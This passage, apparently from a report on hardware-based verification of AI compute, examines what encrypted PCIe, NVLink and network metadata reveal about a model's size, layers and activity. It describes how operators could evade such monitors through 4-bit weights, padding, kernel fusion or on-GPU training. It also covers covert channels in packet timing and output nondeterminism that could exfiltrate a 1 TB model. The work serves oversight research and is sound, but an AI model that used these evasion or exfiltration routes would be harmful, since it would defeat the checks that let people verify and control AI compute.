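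Splitting copies into chunks of uniform size can remove this information. NVIDIA's confidential computing splits them into chunks that averaged about 517 KB in Asad and Grunseid's test, so either model would cross the link as roughly 24,900 chunks. Some information might remain if the software started a new series of chunks for each matrix. With 500,000-byte chunks, for example, a 33.6 MB matrix would end with a short chunk after 67 full ones, and an 8.4 MB matrix would end with one after 16. With 524,288-byte chunks, both matrices would divide exactly, and the monitor would have to rely on any pauses between copies.

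The wide model could look different again if the software joined matrices before copying them. For instance, joining three of the square matrices in each attention layer would produce one 100.7 MB copy instead of three 33.6 MB copies. The monitor could calibrate for this if it knew which loading software the operator used.

The monitor also doesn't know the numerical precision of the weights. Developers often store weights in fewer than 16 bits to save memory, and encryption hides which format they used.

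| Bits per weight | Parameters in 12.9 GB | Width of a 33.6 MB square matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2 billion | Not a whole number |
| 16 | 6.4 billion | 4,096 |
| 8 | 12.9 billion | Not a whole number |
| 4 | 25.8 billion | 8,192 |

A square matrix must have a whole-number width, which rules out two of the formats but leaves 16 bits and 4 bits. A model with 32 layers of width 8,192 at 4 bits would produce the same set of copies as the 32-layer model in the example: 128 of 33.6 MB and 64 of 134.2 MB. An operator could therefore declare a model with 6.4 billion parameters and load one with 25.8 billion without changing the size or number of copies. 4-bit formats usually include scaling factors, which might reveal the difference unless the operator stored them with other data.

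The speed of token generation wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two models either. Most of the time in each step usually goes to reading the weights from memory, and both models' weights take up the same number of bytes. Processing a prompt requires four times as much arithmetic for the larger model, so it should take longer unless the GPU does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast.

Loaded volume can also be a poor guide to how much computation a model does. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights. DeepSeek V3, Petrie and Aarne's example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. If a monitor covered all the GPUs the model was loaded onto, it would detect all 671 billion arriving and could greatly overestimate the computation per token.

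### The loss of layer-by-layer evidence

Hua and colleagues recovered layer sizes from memory addresses, and DeepSniffer also needed the timing of individual kernels. Newer hardware and software make both harder to observe.

With HBM, a monitor loses the address trace because the connections between the memory and the GPU are inside the package. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that adding taps to those connections would be "very difficult".

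Kernel launches still cross PCIe, and counting them could help a monitor estimate how many layers a model has. Asad and Grunseid's imitation model had 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, which accounts for 180 of its 181 launches. A monitor that knew the software used five kernels per layer could divide 180 by five to get the correct 36 layers. Without that knowledge, the same count would also fit 45 layers with four kernels each or 30 layers with six.

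Kernel fusion changes the number of kernel launches. Developers often combine several operations into one kernel so the GPU can keep intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory. If they fused the five kernels in each layer into two, the model would need 72 launches for its layers instead of 180. The monitor would therefore need new calibration runs whenever the operator changed the software.

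CUDA graphs can remove the individual launches completely, which leaves the monitor with only the total time for each generation step.

That total wouldn't reliably distinguish the two 6.4-billion-parameter models. At 3 TB per second, an H100 would need about 4.3 milliseconds to read either model's 12.9 GB of weights. The 128-layer model would probably take longer in practice because it has to run more operations in sequence, but a difference in software could have the same effect.

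The widely used serving program vLLM still leaves a partial record because it splits its CUDA graph at every attention layer and so sends multiple commands per step. Asad and Grunseid estimate about 185 per step for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They divided the slowdown from encryption by the extra time per launch and did not count launches on the link. If the estimate is right, vLLM's traffic could give a calibrated monitor some information about the number of layers.

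Operators would be reluctant to turn off CUDA graphs for a monitor's benefit. In the same vLLM test with encryption, the model produced 1,179 tokens per second with graphs and 127 without them. A rule that required separate launches would greatly reduce throughput, at least for small batches like the ones in this test.

### Traffic between GPUs

Models that run on several GPUs create another source of evidence, because the GPUs have to exchange data. The pattern depends on how the developer divides the work:

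- In data parallelism, groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model, train on different examples and exchange gradients at the end of each step.
- In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers and pass intermediate results from one to the next.
- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the matrices within each layer and combine their results as they go.

*LLMPrism* shows that ordinary network records are enough to tell data parallelism from pipeline parallelism. Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud used the start time, duration, size, source and destination of each network flow. They divided the flows between each pair of GPUs into training steps by looking for changes in the intervals between flows. If the flows within a step were usually all the same size, the researchers classified the pair as using pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism,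 which moves much more data, usually produced flows of several sizes.

They then corrected mistakes using the fact that data-parallel GPUs form groups. If GPU A shares gradients with B, and B shares them with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, this raised accuracy from 96 to 100 per cent with one minute of data. In another 1,024-GPU test, their reconstructed training timeline differed from a software profiler's by at most 0.3 per cent.

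They also identified 19 separate jobs in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs and checked the result with the users. Identifying the jobs required a map of which GPUs were in each server. A cloud provider has this map, but an outside monitor would have to obtain and verify it.

None of the users was trying to hide anything. The rule for telling the two kinds of parallelism apart looks easy to defeat, because an operator could divide gradients into equal pieces to make data parallelism resemble pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism would still send much more data than pipeline parallelism, so a monitor could also test for volume. An operator could defeat that test by padding the pipeline traffic, but the padding would use network capacity.

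*LLMPrism* recovers how a job is organised, not the model's architecture. A monitor might also be able to work out the model's width. In pipeline parallelism, the amount of data one GPU passes to the next is roughly the number of tokens in the batch multiplied by the model's width and the bytes per number. At 16 bits per number, a batch of 4,096 tokens and a width of 4,096 gives 33.6 MB. A batch of 8,192 tokens and a width of 2,048 gives the same figure, so the monitor would need to know the batch size too.

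Tensor parallelism should reveal more about the layers. Asad and Grunseid explain that the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer at every step. The 128-layer model would therefore need four times as many exchanges per step as the 32-layer one. CUDA graphs don't remove these exchanges, and encrypting NVLink hides their contents but probably not their timing. A monitor on NVLink might count layers by counting these exchanges, although nobody appears to have tried.

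Getting access would be difficult. Tensor-parallel traffic usually stays inside one server, where network switches can't record it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers tapping NVLink as difficult as tapping HBM. Operators can also avoid tensor parallelism for some models. Asad and Grunseid recommend other arrangements for long prompts because those arrangements reduce encryption overhead. Zhang and colleagues measured NVLink traffic indirectly, but only to identify a program from a list of 18 known ones, and five of the ten neural networks on that list were simple ones such as a regression model.

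Studies of wireless networks offer some evidence about encrypted traffic. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attacker who records the size, direction and timing of encrypted Wi-Fi packets during training. The attacker tries to tell whether each device is training a convolutional network or a recurrent network (a type that processes sequences one item at a time), and labels anything else as unknown. *FLINT* (2026) has a similar goal on 5G networks, but uses information from the radio signal instead of individual packets. Separating two broad families of model is much easier than recovering layers. These devices also regularly send model updates across the network, whereas a GPU running inference keeps its weights in memory.

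Knowing which accelerators exchange data could be useful even without knowing the model's architecture. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to limit the total computation that goes into a model. Each accelerator's interlock would count that accelerator's operations and attach a log of them to outgoing data, along with any logs received from others. If accelerator A performed 2,000 operations and sent the result to B, and B performed another 1,000 before sending it back, A's log would show 3,000 in total. The log would keep a separate entry for each accelerator so that A's first 2,000 operations weren't counted twice.

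The log would take up only about 30 MB for a million accelerators. But the method needs a reliable count from each accelerator, and an operator could evade it by importing results from an earlier run as "new" data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to approve outside data, or impose a long delay before the accelerators could use it.

### What the evidence covers

The table applies to a monitor on one accelerator's PCIe link. "Demonstrated" means researchers have done it in an experiment, even if only with small models or short lists. "Inferred" means it follows from a calculation or a related experiment. "Unsupported" means none of the studies covered here gives good reason to expect it to work. A cooperative operator runs ordinary software and provides honest calibration runs, while an adversarial one reshapes the traffic to mislead the monitor.

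| Question | Plaintext access | Metadata, cooperative operator | Metadata, adversarial operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the GPU active? | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, if the work causes transfers | Unsupported |
| How much data did it load? | Demonstrated | Inferred | Inferred, as an upper limit |
| How fast does it produce output? | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred, as an upper limit |
| Which known model is it running? | Demonstrated | Demonstrated, on a short list | Unsupported |
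| Is it training or running inference? | Inferred | Inferred | Unsupported |
| What is its layer structure? | Demonstrated | Inferred, if copies or launches match layers | Unsupported |
| What are its weights? | Demonstrated | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Most of the "demonstrated" entries for plaintext come from the Hermes attack on small image classifiers. The known-model entry for metadata comes from Tan and colleagues' test on ten networks training in TensorFlow, so it may not apply to a language model that runs from a CUDA graph.

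Output rate is also ambiguous. A GPU may return the tokens for all its current users in one small copy, so a monitor could count steps from the copies, but not tokens. The size of each copy could help if the software didn't pad it. Software could also hold back tokens and send several steps' worth at once.

The entry for training or inference is based on the data each has to transfer. Inference regularly returns tokens, while training takes in examples and occasionally sends out a saved copy of the weights. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model, that copy would be another 12.9 GB burst, in the opposite direction from loading, which a monitor should notice easily. Neither of the 2026 classifiers relied on PCIe traffic alone, so their results don't establish whether a monitor could reliably distinguish training from inference this way.

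### The case for relying on metadata

Metadata is most convincing when a rule caps communication, because an operator can't evade the cap by adding dummy traffic, which only raises the total.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything else. Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes four bytes. The group needs to send about 1 MB per second. If the slow connection were capped at that rate, exchanging 12.9 GB of gradients with another group would take about three and a half hours. A monitor could enforce this cap by counting bytes, without identifying the model or reading any of the data.

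The gap between the two uses is large, but developers could narrow it by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. The limit would need regular review, and it wouldn't stop training that fits within one group of chips.

A metadata monitor would be easier for an operator to accept than one that reads plaintext, because it works with confidential computing turned on, never receives the weights and requires little knowledge of the accelerator's design. A company that refused to install an interlock might agree to a device that only counts and times packets.

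Combining metadata with other signals would make deception harder. Petrie and Aarne argue that an attacker has to falsify every independent source of measurement to avoid detection. An operator claiming to serve customers would need a power signal that looked like inference and enough outgoing data to match its declared token count. The operator could send dummy output to reach that count, but an inspector could compare the count with customer records.

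### The case against it

The biggest weakness of monitoring only the link is that a GPU can do a lot of work without using it. A billion training tokens at four bytes each take only 4 GB, which can fit in GPU memory beside a small model. The operator could load both and train for a long time with very little PCIe traffic. Sending out the finished weights all at once would cause a burst of traffic, but the operator could instead send them slowly among ordinary responses or run the new model on the same GPU.

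Reshaping traffic can also add little overhead. PCIe is almost idle while a language model generates tokens, which leaves ample bandwidth for dummy transfers. CloakLM raised traffic during loading without measurably slowing the model afterwards, and Telekine's fixed schedule added only a few percentage points to training time. Disguising training from a power meter added much more overhead in the studies that tested it. No published study has tested a monitor that uses only PCIe metadata against an operator who is trying to deceive it, so there are no error rates on which to base a rule.

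Even an accurate measurement may fit several explanations. In the transformer example, a monitor could catch an operator who declared a 12.9 GB model and loaded 50 GB, but not one who loaded a different 12.9 GB model in the same pattern or padded a smaller one to the same size.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get stronger evidence without giving inspectors the plaintext. A device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of everything that passes through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later, they could pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent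 chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues treat metadata as a security risk rather than a source of evidence. An operator can hide messages in packet timing, for example by varying how many packets it sends in each interval. They calculate that this method could carry up to 19 hidden bits every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, and that reordering packets from different connections could carry far more. Their device would therefore release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite header fields that could also hide messages.

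The complete design hasn't been tested yet. It also depends on rerunning AI computations almost exactly, because small unexplained differences in a model's output can hide information too. These differences could leak an estimated total of about 0.1 bits per token, enough for a cluster of 200,000 busy GPUs to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

The device checks what leaves the data centre, so it could miss a hidden computation whose results stayed inside or needed only a few bits to send. Cankaya and colleagues say that detecting such work would also require measurements within the cluster, such as taps on the network between servers.
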